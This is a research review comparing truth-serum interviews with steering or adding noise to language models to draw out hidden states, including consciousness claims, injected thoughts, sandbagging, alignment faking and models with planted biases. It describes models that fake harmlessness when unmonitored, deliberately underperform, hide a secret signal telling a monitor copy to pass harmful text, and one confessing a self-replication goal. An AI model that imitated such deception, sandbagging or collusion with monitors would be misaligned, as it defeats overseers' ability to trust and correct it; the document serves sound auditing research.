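The factual questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The improvement suggests that the features are related to honesty in general. But the model with suppressed deception features was compared with one whose deception features were amplified, not with an unmodified model, so amplification could account for the whole difference. Even with suppression, more than half the answers were untrue.

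The harmful-content test checked whether suppression had merely switched off the model's safety training. It apparently had not, since the model still produced almost no violent or sexual material. But a trained habit of denying consciousness could be separate from those refusals, and suppression might have removed only that habit.

The results from the three other prompts are harder for Berg and colleagues to explain. One prompt had the model write about Roman history, another had it write about consciousness, and the third asked the question straight away. If suppression removed a trained denial, the model should have dropped the denial under these prompts too, but it never claimed any experience. Berg and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect depends on self-referential processing. It could equally depend on style. The self-focus prompt reads like a meditation exercise, and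 replies under suppression, such as "Yes. I am here. Now.", read like a continuation of it.

Even without steering, seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models claimed experiences in 66% to 100% of trials after the prompt. Six of the seven almost never did after the other prompts, but Claude 4 Opus claimed them in every trial even with no preparation. Berg and colleagues don't describe steering with randomly chosen features, so any disturbance to the model could produce part of the effect in Llama.

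### Two readings of a changed self-report

On one reading, training had taught Llama to deny having experiences, and suppression removed the denial. Such training is common. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) measured denials in 115 models from more than 25 providers, and argues that a model taught to misdescribe its own states cannot be trusted to report on anything else about itself. Šekrst traced where the denials enter OLMo 2, a family of small models. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for the text used in the first stage of training, and well over 2,000 times per billion in the example dialogues used later.

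The other reading is that suppression pushed the model towards text in which claims of experience are common. People wrote most of what a model learns from, and they often describe their experiences. Berg and colleagues concede that a model could reproduce such language without representing it as roleplay, in which case the deception features would have nothing to detect. Šekrst thinks this is what happens. Some replies under amplification fit this reading too. In one, the model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", as one would expect from a model pushed towards writing about deception.

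Steering can change how much introspective language a model uses. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) reports that adding an "introspection direction" to a smaller Llama model raised its density of introspective words from 11.2 to 14.1, while its use of mechanical words stayed about the same.

Both readings could be correct. If training added denials to a model that already produced human-sounding text, removing the denials would bring that text back. When Šekrst asked OLMo 2 to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. The same model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Šekrst concludes that the trained denials are no better evidence than the claims.

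*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) tested what else changes when a model stops denying that it has a mind, using three small Llama and Gemma models. One condition removed the direction linked to refusing unsafe requests. Another added a "consciousness vector", made by comparing activations for affirming and denying consciousness. The models then rated how much mind various things have, from 0 to 10.

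| Mind attributed to | Ordinary model | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Natural objects | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

With the vector, the models attributed almost as much mind to technology as to themselves. People who answered the same questions gave technology 1.86. The models' professed belief in God rose as well. If the interventions had only stopped the models from lying about themselves, their ratings of other machines would have had no reason to change. The models seem instead to have become readier to attribute minds to almost anything. Šekrst objects that the vector was bound to raise claims of consciousness, given how Kim and colleagues made it. That objection doesn't apply to removing the refusal direction,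 which had a similar but smaller effect.

Kim and colleagues did not use Berg's features or the self-focus prompt, so their results do not settle what happened in Llama 3.3 70B. A more direct test would start with one model and train two versions that differ only in whether the example dialogues include denials of experience. The first reading would be right if suppressing the deception features raised claims of experience only in the version trained on denials, and the second would be right if it raised them about equally in both. The test would also need a comparison with random features and a question that the version without denials does not already answer "yes" nearly every time, leaving room for an increase.

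Experimenters could also train a model to deny two claims about itself, one known to be true and one known to be false, and then suppress the features. If suppression makes the model more honest, it should admit the true claim and still deny the false one. If it admits both, suppression removes denials whether or not they are lies.

Neither test would establish whether a model has experiences. The claim would still lack corroboration, like Holly Ramona's account under amytal.

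### Noticing an inserted thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Lindsey could check a model's answers about itself because he had created the fact he asked about. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations when it was asked about that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added a word's vector to the activations, and on others he added nothing.

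A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model steered towards bread will soon start writing about bread, and could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, Lindsey saw no false alarms from the models Anthropic had released. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.6%, so the likelihood ratio is probably above 5.

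The 20% figure applies only to injections at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and within a narrow range of strengths, with 2 and 4 working best. With weaker injections, Opus 4.1 typically denied noticing anything. With stronger ones, it showed what Lindsey calls "brain damage". An injection of "dust" made it report a faint speck of dust, as if it could see one, and "vegetables" led it to say that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even stronger injections produced garbled text.

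Successful answers also contained details that nobody could verify. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly in my processing". Lindsey could confirm the injection and its subject, but the model may have invented the vividness. He also tried random vectors, which had to be much larger to have any effect. The model detected them in 9 of 100 trials and named words with no discernible pattern, such as "Pennsylvania".

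This is a known-answer test of a narrow ability, noticing that something has just changed in the activations. It doesn't test whether a model can report a lasting preference. The false-alarm trials leave the model undisturbed, because the disturbance is what it is supposed to report, so they can't show how often a disturbed model admits to something untrue. Lindsey partly filled this gap by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

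In another of Lindsey's experiments, however, perturbation produced false admissions. He wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident. When he also injected the vector for that word into the activations before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector afterwards had no similar effect. Lindsey infers that the model checks what it had earlier been about to say. That is a reasonable conclusion, but he had altered the activations it was checking, and the model was wrong about who had chosen the word.

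### Replications and the effect of removing refusals

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 words on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, not counting incoherent replies. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials, and Llama gave none in 50. But neither model named the right word more than 14% of the time at any layer, and 75% of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple".

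Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. If so, a model's "yes" deserves much more trust than the word that follows it. But even the "yes" may reflect something simpler than access to an internal state. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises the objection that models cannot reliably tell a change in their activations from a change in the text they were given.

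In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained refusals were hiding true reports in Gemma3-27B. Like Kim and colleagues, they removed the refusal direction. They also tested the base model, the version not yet trained to act as an assistant.

| Gemma3-27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none | Likelihood ratio |
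|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% | about 1 |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% | no false alarms to divide by |
| Assistant with refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 8.7 |

The false alarms in the last row come from a disinhibited model reporting injections that didn't happen. Removing the refusal direction introduced these errors but raised true reports sixfold, and a report was still good evidence of an injection. This is the best support so far for the idea that trained denial can hide a true answer. Lederman and Mahowald found a related sign in Qwen and Llama. Even when these models answered no, the probability of a yes relative to a no was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than normal in the middle layers, then fell in the late ones.

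The base model gives a reason not to take that idea too far. It had never learned an assistant's refusals, and it reported injections as often when there were none as when there were. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms fell to about zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The training that teaches a model to deny things can also teach it not to say yes indiscriminately, so removing its denials could expose true reports or bring back indiscriminate ones. Berg and colleagues had no control trials in which there was nothing to report, because nobody knows of a state in which Llama would certainly be unconscious but still answer questions.

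Reporting an emotion seems harder than noticing an injected word. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) kept a vector for pain switched on while asking models about their own state. At about the strength used in earlier work, 1.9% of reports named pain in one of five set-ups, and none did in the other four. Yet an unsteered model could recognise injected emotions from the answers the steered models had written. At higher strengths, the reports turned into what the paper calls "steered prose". The vector evidently changed the models' writing more readily than it led them to report pain, as the second reading of Berg's result would predict.

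The form of the question may also matter. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that steering moved models' numerical self-ratings significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 model-concept combinations. But the steering continued while the models answered, so it could have changed the numbers directly.

### Leading questions under perturbation

MacDonald feared that a confident question could lead a drugged suspect to falsely answer yes. Several experiments come close to testing how perturbed language models respond to confident questions.

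Lindsey asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining that he might inject a thought. It said yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one, a likelihood ratio of only about 2. The reply suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept in only 2 of the 50 trials with an injection.

Macar and colleagues compared seven wordings of the question. One described injected thoughts as strong associations on the tip of the tongue, which gives a model a good idea of what to say. With that wording, both models they tested gave more false alarms and detected fewer real injections. A wording that called injections rare and asked for caution produced no false alarms. But they counted false alarms in models without an injection, so those counts show how a leading question affects an undisturbed model.

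Lederman and Mahowald came closest to combining the two. They told Qwen they could give it the sensation of having hands, and would do so in half of the trials. Then they injected an unrelated word and asked whether it could feel that it had hands. At one layer and strength, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time. At the same layer, averaged over several strengths, it reported real injections 54% of the time, so it was less than twice as likely to answer yes when the claim was true.

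They used the same script to ask whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without an injection, Qwen always said no, but with one it said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies. Direct questions without this build-up rarely misled it. Under injection, it said it had a physical form in only 0.4% of trials, though it claimed a special interest in fruits in 22.7%, which may be connected with the apples. This suggests that the build-up and the injection together produced false answers that neither produced alone. The comparison is loose because the direct questions differed in content and their figures average over many layers and strengths.

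Lederman and Mahowald also tested a more direct hint by writing the injected word into the model's earlier reply. At one layer, this raised the rate at which Qwen correctly named the word from 6.1% to 23.8%. An examiner who knows the answer can evidently leak it to a model, as Fisher may have done with his hypnotised soldiers. When the word was written into the reply but not injected, neither model falsely reported an injection. The hint was always correct on injection trials, so the experiment does not show whether a perturbed model would accept a wrong one.

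None of these experiments tests a model on the same false claim with both neutral and leading wording, with and without perturbation. Berg and colleagues combined different prompts with steering, but they asked about consciousness, and nobody can tell which answers were false.

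## How far the comparison between drug and perturbation holds

In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) describe one experiment as an attempt to "intoxicate" models. They cite Bimmerle, who noted in a survey for the CIA that sedatives can "disrupt defensive patterns", and ask whether something similar would make a language model reveal bad behaviour. In a footnote they add that most countries ban drugging suspects, and that researchers should think about the ethics of doing the equivalent to AI systems. When Roger published *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, a reader compared adding noise with making people drunk. Roger agreed and said an earlier draft had "making LLMs drunk" in its title.

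Neither work takes the comparison much beyond the idea that both methods weaken the subject's guard. Bimmerle had also warned that the drugs disturb the wanted information as well as the will to withhold it. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of the two sets of experiments, so most of what follows is inferred from them.

### Disturbing the guard and the answer together

Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned 36 models to choose between two actions in role-play scenarios. Half always chose the harmless action, while the other half, the fakers, chose the harmful one when the prompt implied that nobody would catch them. The researchers paired every faker with every harmless model, which made 324 pairs, and tested each pair only on prompts where both models behaved well. They added noise to the models' activations and guessed that the faker was whichever model shifted more towards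 harmful actions. They were right for 98% of the pairs.

The harmless models barely changed, so the noise did not make every model misbehave. No amytal study had a comparison this good. But a model that fakes harmlessness has to read a sentence about monitoring and act on it, and the noise may have disrupted its reading of that sentence instead of weakening any restraint. The model would then have chosen as if nobody were watching because it had lost track of the monitoring. A harmless model could lose track of it too without changing its answer, since it had learned to choose the harmless action whether or not it was monitored.

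A barbiturate raises the same doubt, because it impairs judgement and memory as well as restraint. A perturbation also doesn't need a meaningful direction to loosen a model's restraint. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

The effects of both interventions also depend on dose. An amytal interviewer had a few useful minutes after the subject stopped being guarded and before they fell asleep. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) measured comparable damage to a language model with perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppressing a deception-related direction taken from the prompts gave a perplexity of 5 at half strength, 7 at full strength and 14 at 1.5 times full strength. Suppressing one taken from the model's replies gave 8, 48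 and 276, and was also less effective at steering the model.

Fluent falsehoods are harder for a reader to spot than garbled text. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, asked a model with no planted secret what it would admit in a simulation where honesty had no consequences. It replied that its goal was "to prioritize self-replication and data accumulation", and described its tactics. They had not perturbed this model, so the prompt alone produced the detailed and alarming confession. Some of the soldiers at Fort Dix similarly gave details of things that had never happened.

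Perturbing a model can also change how much it appears to disclose without changing the underlying evidence. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered a model along a direction linked to hiding its instructions. Counting words of disclosure showed a large effect, as the share of replies containing them fell from 43.8% to 21.9%. But a second model that judged the meaning of the same replies flagged them about as often as before.

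### What a restored ability proves

A correct solution proves that a perturbed model has an ability, but not that it had been hiding the ability before.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested ways of detecting such concealment. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two. Afterwards, the researchers added noise to the weights of the two underperforming models, as Tice and colleagues had done, and calculated the same ratio of noisy to ordinary scores. It averaged 1.09 on tests where the models were holding back and 1.04 where they were not. Tice and colleagues had reasoned that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already doing its best, but a model can fall short of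 its best without deliberately underperforming.

Training restored performance much better than noise did. Training on one correct worked example brought both underperforming models back to full performance on a given test. It sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming deliberately, so Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing deliberate underperformance may be easier than detecting it. A developer who only needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous can rely on its performance and ignore the motive. The French court in the aphasia case also needed to know the man's motive, and its only evidence of that was his own statement.

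Asking what a model wants, or why it gave an answer, nearly always yields only the model's own account. Perturbing the model cannot turn that account into a demonstration, but it can suggest a behaviour to look for in the unperturbed model.

### Where models are the better subjects

A doctor who injected amytal could not choose which brain cells it reached. Steering can be more selective, and *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* describes a way to narrow it further by drawing a boundary between the activations typical of honest and dishonest replies and changing only those on the dishonest side. On Llama 3.3 70B, one version of the method raised honesty on the MASK benchmark from 53.6% to 81.2%.

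That version also altered the activations for many ordinary, innocent answers, because they fell near the boundary or on its dishonest side. A judge comparing answers to everyday requests preferred the steered model's to the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. A gentler version, which moves borderline activations very little, reached 42% and still raised honesty to 75.5%.

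Their most striking result comes from a game in which two hidden impostors must lie to win. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the first version and to 80% with the gentler one. The researchers attribute the increase to the impostors' honesty rather than to worse play. The 80% result is better evidence for this, because the first version had badly damaged the model's everyday answers.

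A researcher can also return a model to the same state before each question, so that two interviews differ only in the perturbation. Redlich could not question his volunteers at Yale both drugged and sober without the first interview affecting the second. With a model, a sham perturbation is no harder to run than a real one. The researcher can also plant the secret, although the doubts that Cooney and colleagues raised about what models with planted secrets believe still apply.

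A model with fixed weights retains nothing from a session after it ends, unless somebody leaves the perturbed answers in the conversation or trains the model on them. Holly Ramona, by contrast, left her amytal interview with a new certainty that lasted for years.

Training a model on perturbed answers could pass on traits that a reader would not find in the text. Prasanna and colleagues trained fresh copies of the underlying model on replies to ordinary requests from 14 models with hidden habits, such as a bias towards Russia's interests. The copies picked up the habits and disclosed them more often than the originals did, 65% of the time against 22% under the most insistent prompt. Removing every reply that visibly showed the habit made no significant difference. The original models were unperturbed, so this result is only a reason for caution about using perturbed answers as training data.

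### Where there may be no fact to report

Models may be worse subjects than people when the question is about themselves. A soldier at Fort Dix either had a child or did not, whatever he said under the drug, but there may be no equally settled fact about a model's goals. Prasanna and colleagues found that the goals claimed by their model with no secret shared a general theme of gathering users and data, but the details depended largely on the question. Weakening a model's restraint cannot reveal the true answer if nothing in the model determines one.

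People can be just as unsure of their own motives, but the fantasies a patient described under sodium amytal were a real part of his illness. Nobody has shown that a goal a language model invents when perturbed plays a comparable part in its behavior.

Even when a state affects a model's behaviour, the model may not report it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* added a direction linked to pain to Qwen2.5-32B's activations and had the model choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. The model deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials, compared with at most 29% when the direction was linked to sadness. A simple classifier could distinguish the two conditions almost perfectly from the activations. But when asked afterwards what had changed, the model named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Whether or not the direction has anything to do with felt pain, an investigator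 who relied on self-report would have missed it.

### The case for perturbation as a source of leads

The best argument for perturbing models is that even unreliable answers can be useful if they are easy to check. In Roger's example, a secret signal would tell another copy of the model, acting as a monitor, to let harmful text through. An investigator would have almost no chance of guessing the signal but could easily test a candidate. If noise makes the model produce the right signal once in 10,000 attempts, the other 9,999 take little effort to rule out. By contrast, police could not have dug in 10,000 places to check what MacDonald's suspect in Denver said.

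Steering has already supplied leads that an investigator could use. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* describes giving an AI investigator a steering tool to look for hidden habits in specially trained models. The investigator found the habit in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. This shows that steering can reveal many more of the hidden habits that exist. Every model tested had a habit, so the result does not show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

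Repeating the runs can also remove some of the errors that perturbation causes. Suppose a perturbed model gives its secret word in 20% of runs, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 2%. After 1,000 runs, the secret word will have appeared about 200 times and the most common wrong answer at most about 20 times. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) similarly treats answers that remain consistent under noise as evidence that the model knows the correct one.

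The argument fails when the runs share a bias, such as Qwen's habit of guessing "apple" when asked about an injected word. If a model answers "apple" in 40% of runs and the truth in 20%, more runs only make the wrong answer look more certain. The censored models that Casademunt and colleagues studied had a similar bias from training, and pooling ten steered answers to each question did not remove it. Likewise, the Denver suspect could have repeated his story about an unknown killer every night for a month, and the repetition would not have shown that it was true.

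### How to test a perturbation

A fair test needs models with no secret. The Fort Dix interviews included no innocent soldiers, so their rate of false confessions is unknown. Prasanna and colleagues gave an AI auditor 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model and asked what it was hiding. When the prompt had forbidden the model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden habit only 8% of the time. Human investigators made the same mistake in Taylor's game, where the second team initially accused all three innocent models. The first team had given those models distracting quirks, such as double negatives. Models with no secret should also go through the same training in denial as the others, so that the two groups differ only in whether they have a secret.

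Each perturbation needs a sham control. Clymer and colleagues at first thought they had found a direction that made models believe it was safe to misbehave, because adding it identified every faker. But subtracting the direction, which should have had the opposite effect, worked equally well, and so did noise. Dysken's saline interviews had revealed the same kind of error in the case for amytal.

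A random direction of the same length is sometimes too weak to serve as a sham treatment. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, random vectors left perplexity near normal at strengths where the deception directions severely disrupted it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* solves this by rescaling each random direction until it disturbs the model's choice of next word as much as the direction being tested does. It also has an undisturbed model read the altered answers and report on them, to show how much could be inferred from the text alone.

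The questioner should also ask about things that never happened. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) asked a small Llama model whether it had noticed an injected thought. With a strong injection at the first layer, it appeared to detect 97% of injected thoughts. But the same injection also made the model more likely to say yes to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. It multiplied the odds of a yes by about 24 for questions about the injected thought and by about 25 for the other questions. When asked which of ten sentences contained the injection, a task where a general bias towards yes doesn't help, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

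Obvious falsehoods alone are too easy a test. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that injections changed the probability of a yes by less than 0.2% on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8% on questions the model often got wrong and up to 39.1% on questions about the injection itself. The false events should therefore be about as plausible, and as hard to rule out, as the secret.

Questions should be worded neutrally, for the reason MacDonald gave about asking a drugged man whether he did steal the money. Ideally the questioner should not know the answer, which was the purpose of the sealed envelope at Northwestern. Whoever scores the replies should not know it at first either, like the auditor that Cywiński and colleagues used. Someone who knows the secret may see traces of it everywhere, as in the Yale volunteers' cover stories.

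Researchers should report results at several perturbation strengths, from no visible effect to gibberish, and use separate practice questions to choose the strength for the main test. If they use the final test to choose, they will tend to pick a setting that makes the method look better than it is. The search has to be repeated for each model because settings do not transfer well. In *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, the best layer was about 30% of the way through Llama and 50% of the way through a Qwen model.

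The judges in *Ramona* had only a therapist's notes of the interview. Researchers who perturb a model can keep every prompt and answer, including the refusals and the nonsense, and record which layer they perturbed, how strongly, and with what random numbers. Anyone with the same model can then repeat the interview almost exactly, which no court could do with an amytal interview.

Finally, as Orne insisted, an admission needs support from something other than the interview. A second admission under another perturbation does not count, just as a soldier's agreement the next morning with what he had said the day before does not. Tools that read a model's activations may not be independent either. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained language models, or "readers", to answer questions about the activations of another model that was hiding a word.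 In one comparison, a reader trained on an ordinary model recovered the word 94% of the time. Readers trained on a model hiding the same word recovered it only 35% of the time, though the information was still present inside them. The most convincing support is how the unperturbed model behaves in situations where the secret would affect its behavior.

### An invented test of 200 models

Suppose researchers train 100 models to favour a particular company when giving financial advice and to deny doing so, with ten models for each of ten companies. They train another 100 models to give the same denials but not to favour any company. A questioner who does not know which models are which asks each one whether anything besides the user's interests affects its advice and, if so, what. The questioner also asks each model about a plausible event that never happened, such as an earlier user giving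 it a password to keep.

| Invented counts | Admit a favourite: 100 with one | Admit a favourite: 100 without | Likelihood ratio | Accept the false event: 100 without a favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Random direction, equally disruptive | 22 | 17 | 1.3 | 15 |
| Honesty direction | 56 | 20 | 2.8 | 17 |

Steering raises true admissions from 8 to 56. The random direction accounts for 14 of the extra 48, so the honesty direction adds 34 true admissions beyond what disruption alone would produce, and only 3 false ones. But the investigator still gets all 20 false admissions, and the last column suggests most of them come from a general readiness to say yes.

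If 5% of the models in use had a favourite of this kind, an admission under steering would raise the probability that a given model has one to only about 13%. The 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio of 2.8 runs from about 1.8 to 4.3. Asking each model another thousand times would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the number of models.

Comparison with the models without a favourite can show which admissions are stronger evidence. Suppose that 16 of their 20 false admissions name the same company, Alder, as do 13 of the 56 admissions from models with a favourite. An admission that names Alder then has a ratio of 0.8, so it doesn't support the claim that a model has a favourite. The other companies come up in 43 admissions from models with a favourite and 4 from models without, a ratio of about 11, which would raise the same 5% to 36%. Alder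 could be identified as the stock answer only by testing models with nothing to admit.

That leaves 47 leads to follow first, 41 of which name the right company. The researchers turn off the steering and ask each of the 47 models to compare two loans, then swap the company names and ask again. A model that favours a company should recommend whichever loan carries that company's name. Suppose 39 of the 41 do this, and none of the other six do. The researchers have then established 39 hidden favourites from ordinary behaviour, without needing the confessions as evidence. They have also missed 61, so a model may still have a favourite even if they find none.
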